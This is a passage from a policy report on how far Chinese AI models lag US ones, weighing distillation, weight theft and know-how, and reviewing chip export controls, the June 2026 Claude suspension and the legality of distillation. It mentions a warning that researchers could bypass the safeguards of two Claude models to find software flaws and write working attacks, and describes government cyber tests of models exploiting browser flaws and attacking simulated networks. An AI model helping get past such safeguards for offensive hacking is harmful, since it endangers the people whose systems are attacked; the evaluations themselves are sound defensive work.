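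More recent estimates are slightly longer. 80,000 Hours' estimate from late 2026 is six and a half months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months, based on comparing Z.AI's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, yet people keep describing China as catching up. A follower that stays six months behind is improving as fast as the leader, which can easily look like catching up.

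### Measures that suggest near parity

In April 2026, Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. These figures may still be consistent with a lag of several months. Kimi K3's score of 158 is also about 3% below Fable 5's 163, which corresponds to a lag of four months. On the same scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, is only 23% below Fable 5.

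Some rankings put Kimi K3 close to the front or even ahead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by Arena, a company that evaluates AI models. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking and cost 40% less. scaling01 calculates a backward-looking lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the research company Artificial Analysis. But agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index, so it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

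Moonshot's own results also need care, because a different selection of tests could have produced quite different results. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the tests covered vision or agent tasks, and none covered cyber attacks or very long texts.

### Cyber tests by the UK and US governments

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks for the models to attack. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of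 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. In another, they had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

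| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier, but far behind the US models. The two institutes did not express the difference in months. AISI had warned that its earlier result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3 apparently had not matched those jumps three months later.

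*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out two limits of the assessment. The institutes tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on the browser test, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. The simulated network also had no active defenders, but this made the attack easier for every model.

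### Whether followers do worse on unseen tasks

Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the lag measured on those tests may understate the real one. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to public tests. Lambert has observed something similar about Chinese developers, who need good scores to win attention.

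Two comparisons support this. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber, programming, science and mathematics and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On the ECI, the two models differed by 6.5 points, or nearly six months of frontier progress. CAISI and Epoch AI used different tests and may have used different settings, so tuning may not explain the whole discrepancy. The stronger evidence is that Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI mostly keeps private. GPT-5.2 Pro was seven months old at the time, so Kimi K3's lag was longer on those problems than on the ECI as a whole.

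Users have also reported a difference, and Moonshot itself acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, guesses in *On Kimi K3* that the model is six months behind, with four months as the minimum. He thinks its benchmark scores probably overstate its practical performance, partly because Moonshot reported all of them at maximum effort, which usually takes many more tokens than the US models need.

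The government tests suggest a smaller effect. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months on its own cyber tasks, close to Epoch AI's four to six months for open models on public tests. Tuning might therefore hide a few months of the lag on some subjects, but probably not a year.

Comparing only public models also understates the gap, because it leaves out withheld ones. Anthropic staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected partners got it on 7 April, but Anthropic never sold it generally. scaling01 estimates its ECI score at about 161, based on rough conversions of Anthropic's own scores, and expects Chinese models to reach that level between December 2026 and March 2027 if recent trends continue. That would be 9 to 11 months after the partners got it, roughly twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag.

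### The dispute over distillation's share

In The Straits Times, a US official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, and people close to Chinese developers disagreed, but neither side offered a calculation.

Epoch AI has come closest to estimating how much these channels contribute. It tentatively puts the saving in compute at several-fold, which would not make up for a tenfold shortage. It thinks the capability gap has stayed fairly stable because the compute gap has too. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be widening.

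Lambert, who thinks that reinforcement learning is making distillation less important, had already said in February 2026 that he would not call it a crucial factor in how well Chinese developers post-train their models. Beren Millidge agrees that people have overstated the importance of distillation, and he expects Chinese progress to continue without it. US developers pay mathematicians, scientists and doctors to write worked solutions, and Millidge argues that China has plenty of experts who could do the same. He thinks Chinese developers distil because a model's answers are much cheaper than an expert's.

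Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, is less optimistic about the short term. He writes in his newsletter, Interconnected, that China has no real industry supplying such data, and one team told him that the vendors it had tried were unreliable. But he thinks demand would soon create an industry, since the business needs little capital or technology. He therefore expects the end of distillation to be a temporary setback. He expects it to hurt independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax more than those inside large companies, which can use data from their other businesses.

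Xu supported this distinction by noting that Anthropic had accused only independent developers, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi too. A large company may need distillation less, but having plenty of its own data evidently does not remove the temptation to distill.

### Whether the timing fits

The gap narrowed most between September 2023 and January 2025, from 26 points to 3. US agencies date the earliest distillation campaigns to late 2024. Between January and November 2025, as more companies allegedly began distilling, the gap widened to 9 points. The best Chinese score barely changed between July and December 2025, though nobody had yet cut off access to the models allegedly being distilled.

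This seriously weakens the claim that the known campaigns explain the narrowing. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, since many developers trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023 and 2024. The gap might also have widened further in 2025 without distillation. But Chinese developers were also training much larger models by then. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 34 times as much training compute as Yi-34B, a leading Chinese model released in November 2023. By January 2025, the ratio between o1 and R1 had fallen to about ten. This smaller difference in training compute would have narrowed the gap even without copying.

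Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no influence on Kimi K3, although US agencies list it among Moonshot's teachers. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and withdrew its two most advanced models in June after a US export directive. A teacher's answers are most useful at the start of post-training, and months of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning usually follow.

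Mowshowitz disagrees and thinks Moonshot probably did distil Fable 5, though he considers this far from the whole explanation. A late round of fine-tuning could fit into 37 days, but pre-training could not have benefited from the distillation.

If a developer needs about three months to use a teacher model's answers, Kimi K3 could have learned only from models available by mid-April 2026. The best of these, GPT-5.4 Pro, scores 157.7 on the ECI, while estimates for Kimi K3 range from 155.5 to 158. This is about what one would expect if Kimi K3 had been distilled well from those models, but also if its developer had worked independently and stayed four or five months behind all along.

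### Whether the volume was large enough

In February, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect at most on its next model, but he thought the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns could matter. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per answer, those two campaigns would have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the low estimate of 1,000 tokens per answer, they would have produced about 16 billion. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set has 20 billion.

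Anthropic's September figures, which show 12 million requests from DeepSeek, weaken the argument that DeepSeek collected too little data. But DeepSeek made those requests in July 2026, so they could have helped only later models, not R1 or V4 Pro.

The volume was large enough to supply most of a fine-tuning stage for several companies, but it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, which Lambert and Millidge think has produced most of the recent gains.

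### Natural experiments

If distillation matters a lot, followers should do worse where they cannot get the leader's answers. Cyber attacks are a possible test, because safeguards on the public versions of US models limit their answers in this area. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. A distiller could collect plenty of answers about ordinary programming but few complete exploits.

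The other results do not fit this explanation well. GLM-5.2's lag on cyber tasks was about the same as the general lag of open models, even though its developer faced the same safeguards. Kimi K3 was more than seven months behind on FrontierMath, but US providers do not restrict mathematics. Cyber tasks and mathematics may both be hard and need more reinforcement learning than Moonshot had the resources to do.

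Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is another possible test. Chinese progress did not slow while Anthropic withheld it. Between Kimi K2.6 in April and Kimi K3 in July, the best Chinese score rose by four to six points, compared with the 3.5 or so that the US frontier normally gains in that time. However, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which scores about 158, from late April, so Chinese developers could still distill from a model at least as good as the one they were building. The test would be more informative if every US company withheld its best model for six months or more.

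The tighter defences of autumn 2026 come closer to that. The insiders' predictions of delays at Z.AI and Moonshot fit Xu's view that independent developers would suffer most, though limits on rented chips may also be part of the cause. Few models released since then could show an effect, because a model released in October or November would mostly have learned from answers collected before the defences tightened.

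### A rough division between the channels

80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. If both countries used equally good methods and their effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, that gap would put China about 12 months behind. The measured lag is six and a half months, which corresponds to only a 4.3-fold gap in effective compute. Something therefore makes Chinese compute nearly four times as effective, which shortens the lag by almost six months.

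Distillation could account for much of this. The third-hand forecast from DeepSeek's researchers implies it saves three to six months. At fifteenfold growth a year, that equals a two- to fourfold gain in effective compute, which agrees with Epoch AI's several-fold estimate. The two estimates may not be fully independent, since DeepSeek's researchers may have read the same papers as Epoch.

But the calculation depends heavily on the 16-fold figure, which compares countries rather than developers. US computing power is divided among several rival companies and hundreds of millions of users. If the leading US developers have only ten times as much compute for research and training as the leading Chinese ones, the expected lag is about ten months, which leaves less than four months to explain. Tuning to public tests would explain part of that, and so would any of Chinese developers' own methods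 that US developers have not adopted.

The effect of know-how is harder to isolate. Because know-how flows in both directions, it may leave the lag almost unchanged even though Chinese developers would be much further behind without it. Comparing scores can't show this, because there is no group of Chinese developers who worked without foreign research such as the transformer paper.

Stolen weights should be easier to detect, because a follower that released a stolen frontier model would catch up almost overnight. Epoch AI has not measured a lag below four months since 2023, and no public Chinese model shows signs of such a jump, though scores cannot rule out secret use of stolen weights.

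The US official's claim is therefore a much less plausible explanation of how the gap closed between 2023 and early 2025 than of why China is only about six months behind despite having far fewer chips.

### Data that would settle the question

Training records from a Chinese developer would help most, because they would show what share of the fine-tuning examples came from US models, which models produced them and when the developer added them. With enough compute, the developer could also repeat its post-training from the same base model, once with those examples and once with examples from its own or other open models. Testing both versions on private problems would show how many ECI points the US examples added. Nobody has published such a comparison for a model of Kimi K3's size.

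Even without the developers' cooperation, outsiders could compare companies that lost access to US models or rented chips at different times. US providers know when they closed each network of accounts. If distillation is the main factor, the companies cut off first should fall behind the others about one training run later, mostly on skills for which no good open-weight teacher exists. If reinforcement learning and compute matter more, the companies that lost rented chips should fall behind instead. The comparison would also require each developer's compute budget, which Chinese companies rarely disclose.

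## Controls tried so far on chips, access, weights and know-how

The US government has mostly tried to slow Chinese AI by controlling chips. Its only licensing rule for model weights never came into use, and it has generally left developers to decide who may use their models. The main exception was a government order in June 2026 about two Claude models, which led Anthropic to switch them off worldwide for more than two weeks.

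### Chips sold to Chinese companies

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the chip controls. In October 2022 it restricted China's ability to buy advanced AI chips or make its own, and it tightened those rules in October 2023. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the 2023 rule also stopped exports to other countries of chips meant for companies headquartered in China or Macau. The controls cover chips made abroad with US technology, because otherwise they would miss most of Nvidia's, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes.

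BIS has both tightened and loosened its policy. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for licensing shipments of certain chips to China. It limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its users to prevent companies under US restrictions from using the chips remotely.

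### Chips rented in other countries

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips that never enter China. As BIS tightened its rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. These rentals appeared to be legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

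BIS closed most of this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule it announced in mid-November. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a Chinese company access to a large amount of computing power. The rule also covers chips already abroad, so a data centre in Malaysia needs permission before renting that much capacity to a Chinese customer. Systems that only recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

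The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, 750 of them would take five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates R1's training required. A model that needed ten times as much computing would take more than four years. The limit is therefore enough for experiments and small models but not for training a competitive flagship model.

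The rule counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, so splitting one training run into several small rentals would not get around the limit. Separate rentals for separate purposes, such as serving customers in different regions, might still stay below it.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they report their shipments. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips manufactured abroad.

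Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS issued the November rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and put it into force without first asking for public comments. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule had already prohibited these rentals, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. A company that challenged the November rule in court could cite both the earlier advice and the support for the bill against BIS.

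BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

### Early effects of the rental rule

Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Most of the evidence so far is about what companies expect to happen.

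Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but delayed it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that defences against distillation were part of the reason. The rental rule was only a week old at the time and cannot explain much of the delay, though the same person thought the rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company claims a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

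Moonshot forecasts that it would make one major release a year instead of two if it lost all its overseas computing. It may keep some, since BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects defences against distillation to slow smaller updates first, because those depend mainly on post-training, and the rental rule to have more effect on the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. If he is right, delays to updates in early 2027 would suggest that the distillation defences were the cause, while weaker flagships later in the year would suggest the rental rule was. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than some of their rivals do. Analysts told Lin that chips from China's Huawei might fill part of the gap by 2027.

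Demand from China may also be falling. Asian data centres have begun to look for US customers to replace Chinese ones, and one index of rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in November, to $7.19 an hour. Rental prices can fall for many other reasons, so the drop is weak evidence.

### Smuggling and enforcement

Smuggling is hard to measure, but one case suggests its possible scale. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, that would buy 300,000 chips, 400 times the limit in the rental rule. It is not publicly known how many of Megaspeed's chips,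 if any, reached China.

Enforcement against Megaspeed was slow. US authorities opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List until November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send US-controlled goods to a listed company, and BIS normally refuses to grant one.

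Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says the listing will hardly affect Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips, because the department left out a designation that would have extended it to more foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips made abroad. If so, the omission matters mainly for less powerful chips.

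BIS also has limited resources. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. As of July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

### A control on weights that never took effect

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set new limits on chips and introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of some closed models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the date by which companies generally had to comply. That month BIS, by then under President Donald Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it, including the control on weights.

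No one therefore knows from experience how well such a licence works. It would probably have done little against theft, because hackers would have ignored it, but it could have stopped a US company from placing its weights in a foreign data centre with poor security. The Diffusion Rule would also have set minimum security standards from January 2026 for data centres with a special authorisation to receive chips, but the November rule abolished that authorisation too.

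Stealing weights remains illegal under the trade-secret laws that prosecutors used against Linwei Ding. The government can still restrict a particular model by writing to its developer, as it did in June 2026.

### The June 2026 suspension of two Claude models

Developers' bans on Chinese customers, such as Anthropic's, have mainly been company policy. For years BIS held that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export as long as the provider does not hand over the software or its source code. It published three opinions saying so between 2009 and 2014.

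On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick departed from this position in a letter to Anthropic, which had just released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US law can treat giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export even if the technology never leaves the country.

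Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. A provider can usually see which country a request comes from, but the letter restricted access by nationality. Canadian or Indian employees might use an American company's account, and an American might use the models from abroad. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to verify the nationality of every person using its customers' accounts.

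The letter was not about distillation. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, a US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said it had not consulted other departments as it does for licence applications, and did not have to.

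The letter relied on two powers. One section of the 2018 Act allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation allows the bureau to require a licence where goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these powers against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

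On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). S&P Global calls the change only a partial reversal.

The suspension covered about half of the 37 days between Fable 5's release and Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3, which left Moonshot even less time to distil Fable 5. But the letter named only two models, so distillers could keep collecting answers from other models.

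The episode may have more influence as a precedent. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to voluntarily show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS can limit a model's release if they do not follow that process. At the government's request, another developer released its new model first to a small group of partners. A limited first release also delays distillers' access to the model.

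### Whether unauthorised distillation is illegal

US law does not prohibit distillation as such. Whether a particular campaign is illegal depends mainly on how the developer obtained the answers.

The most straightforward claim is breach of contract. Customers accept the provider's terms, including any ban on training competing models, when they open an account. A provider can close the account and sue for damages, but it would have to show how much it lost, which is difficult when nobody outside the rival company knows how much the answers improved its model. A developer that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have accepted the terms. Even if a provider won in a US court, it might struggle to collect money from a company with few assets outside China.

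Trade-secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law forbids others to obtain that information by improper means, such as bribery or misrepresentation, but allows them to study a product to work out how it functions. An answer that a provider sells to any customer is hardly a secret. The provider would have a better case over reasoning traces that it hides, especially if the collector used false identities to extract them. Courts may also consider how much was collected. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to copy a huge number of insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

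The main US law on computer misuse forbids people to access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that it does not cover someone who misuses information they were entitled to see. A paying customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers therefore probably does not break this law. Someone who returns under another name after the provider has banned them is more likely to break it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court ruled against a company that kept using Facebook after a written demand to stop and switched internet addresses to avoid a block.

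None of these cases involved training an AI model, so it is uncertain how a court would apply them. Copyright is unlikely to help providers much, because US courts require a human author.

### Threats, listings and talks

On 23 July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when covert, industrial-scale campaigns become theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

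According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation as of mid-October. The November listings of Megaspeed and six other companies concerned chips. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, but for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. The State Department's October sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus came closer because they punished the alleged use of stolen know-how, but that case did not involve distillation.

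Listing a Chinese developer might achieve less than the threat suggests, because the developer already needs a licence for advanced chips and now for large amounts of rented computing. A listing could also cut it off from Claude or ChatGPT, but only if access to a model counts as an export, which is unsettled. Full Treasury sanctions would be more severe, because they would freeze the company's US assets and stop Americans from doing business with it.

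The Remote Access Security Act could settle some of these questions by giving BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items, which might include models as well as chips. It was still a proposal in November 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Negotiations have produced little on distillation. The July talks in Chengdu brought no firm commitment. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. They met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the day the chip-rental rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official summary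 did not mention chip controls (HeadTopics, *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*). Accounts of the meeting record no agreement on distillation.

China's threatened countermeasures could seriously damage US industry, which needs Chinese rare-earth minerals and already receives far less of them than before the trade war escalated last year. A trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This gives Washington a reason to hold back on sanctions, although it did not stop the chip-rental rule.

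### Limits on publication, visas and hiring

Governments have done much less to control know-how. US export rules can apply to unpublished technical information, but they generally exempt anything a company or university publishes. A US developer can therefore publish most new training methods without a licence, and can decide for itself whether to keep them secret.

Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. The ban covers only a small share of the Chinese researchers who might learn from US laboratories. For those already working there, the main legal restraint is trade-secret law. California, where many of the leading developers are based, does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor, so an employer can sue over stolen files but cannot stop someone from using their general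 skills elsewhere.

China also tries to keep know-how at home. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. This may protect Chinese methods, but it also gives Chinese researchers fewer chances to pick up ideas at American conferences.

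## What the three channels imply for the case for controls

After DeepSeek released R1, many people, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, concluded that US chip controls had failed. Others defend chip controls but object to limits on model access or publication. Most of these disagreements depend on how a lagging country gains AI capability, so the evidence on distillation, theft and the spread of know-how can help test each side's claims.

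### Whether leaks make chip controls futile

The argument that chip controls are futile starts from the claim that the leader's capabilities reach the follower within months. If a follower can copy what the leader developed, it needs fewer chips than the leader did, and chip controls delay it very little. War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, argues that distillation saves so much data and compute that traditional export controls cannot preserve a strategic lead. SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers the chip industry, makes a similar point about know-how, finding that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each generation.

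Since 2023, Chinese models have been seven months behind the latest US models on average, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis's figures make it sound as if this lag should soon disappear, but they measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of each era, and by then the leader has better models.

Supporters of chip controls reply that copying also takes chips. A developer using distillation needs them to train the student model and put it through reinforcement learning, and a thief needs them to run a stolen model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the leading US developers' 16-fold advantage in compute should put them about 13 months ahead. On the same estimate, distillation cuts that lead by about half, to roughly six and a half months.

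The lag formula gives a similar answer. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, doubling China's compute would take about three months off its lag, whether or not its developers distilled. If unrestricted sales reduced the 16-fold gap to fourfold, they would take off about six months, nearly the whole lag.

Some supporters go further and argue that leaks make chips matter more. This doesn't follow from the formula, in which a doubling of compute is worth the same three months with or without leaks. But the formula leaves out how widely each country can use its models. If both countries had equally good models, the one with 16 times as many chips could run 16 times as many copies for its customers, researchers or hackers. In ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* in April 2025, Lennart Heim made the related argument that controls limit a country's whole AI sector more than they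 limit any single training run.

The controls would probably have had a larger effect if fewer chips had got past them. Heim estimates that the chips TSMC made for Huawei in breach of the rules gave China as much computing power as about a million H100s, far more than even the highest estimates of smuggling. 80,000 Hours reports that the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. It nevertheless expects American chips to supply two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. If the 50-fold gap in production became a 50-fold gap in computing power available, China's lag would grow by about five months. This is only a rough guide, because China already has a large stock of chips.

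Enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries.

The argument that controls are futile is stronger if the aim is to keep China from ever reaching a particular capability. Chip controls can delay China, but any given level of capability costs less to reach every year.

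### Whether controls strengthen the follower

Others accept that controls slow China for now but expect them to backfire. They argue that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient and gives Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, so the US eventually loses its lead and its influence. Huang wants to sell China more Nvidia chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. He has an obvious commercial interest in this, but his argument could still be right.

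The efficiency part of the argument is weak, because US companies can adopt the same methods, such as DeepSeek's attention design. The self-reliance part is stronger, but China pursues self-reliance even when the US loosens its controls. When the US approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, the Chinese government told the country's AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect the Chinese chip industry. More sales might therefore do little to keep China dependent. Replacing American chips will also take time. In 2026 Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours.

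Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the two or three years after April 2026, but is less certain about the longer term, when China may make enough chips of its own. Controls could therefore lengthen the lag until about 2029 and shorten it afterwards. That trade-off would be good for the US if the next few years matter most, for instance because AI begins to speed up its own development, but bad if progress stays gradual for decades.

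Some people also expect a crackdown on distillation to backfire. Kevin Xu writes in Interconnected that allowing some distillation may be a good way to keep a competitor behind, since a student model cannot surpass its teacher. Some Chinese executives also worry that relying on distillation will keep them behind. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. He thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would rarely let a company overtake the leader, and he acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind without it.

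Zhang may also have been motivated by a wish to avoid angering the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The newsletter compares distillation to the Soviet Union's policy of copying American microchips exactly, which left the Soviet industry permanently behind.

The comparison has limits, because a company can distil and innovate at the same time. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that distillation generates data on American infrastructure, which frees Chinese developers' own chips for other work that could include original research. If ByteDance catches up with the distillers over the next two years, that would be some evidence for Xu's view, though ByteDance is much richer than most of them.

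### What a lead of a few months is good for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible "to give us the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively", as Qian quotes him. By pacing he means slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. His argument assumes that the lead limits how long the US can slow down, and that the US would use the time for safety.

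The first assumption may be too pessimistic. ChinaTalk puts the real US lead at about nine months, because US companies keep their best models internal for longer than Chinese ones do. A slowdown would also use up the lead more slowly than people expect. If US developers gave up half their compute, they would lose about three months by the lag formula, provided their compute then kept growing at the old rate. If they stopped entirely, Chinese developers would soon have less to copy. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind would need about a year to catch up. ChinaTalk concludes that the US could regulate AI without reaching an agreement with China first.

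This conclusion depends on China continuing to rely on American progress and to lack chips. The US could not slow down for long if China were about to become self-sufficient in AI research or chips.

The second assumption is harder to defend. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used the small lead as a reason to hurry, saying that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counted. US companies also compete with one another, so a larger lead over China would not by itself give any of them time to spare. Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. A government could reduce this risk by deciding in advance how large a lead would trigger a slowdown and how long the slowdown would last.

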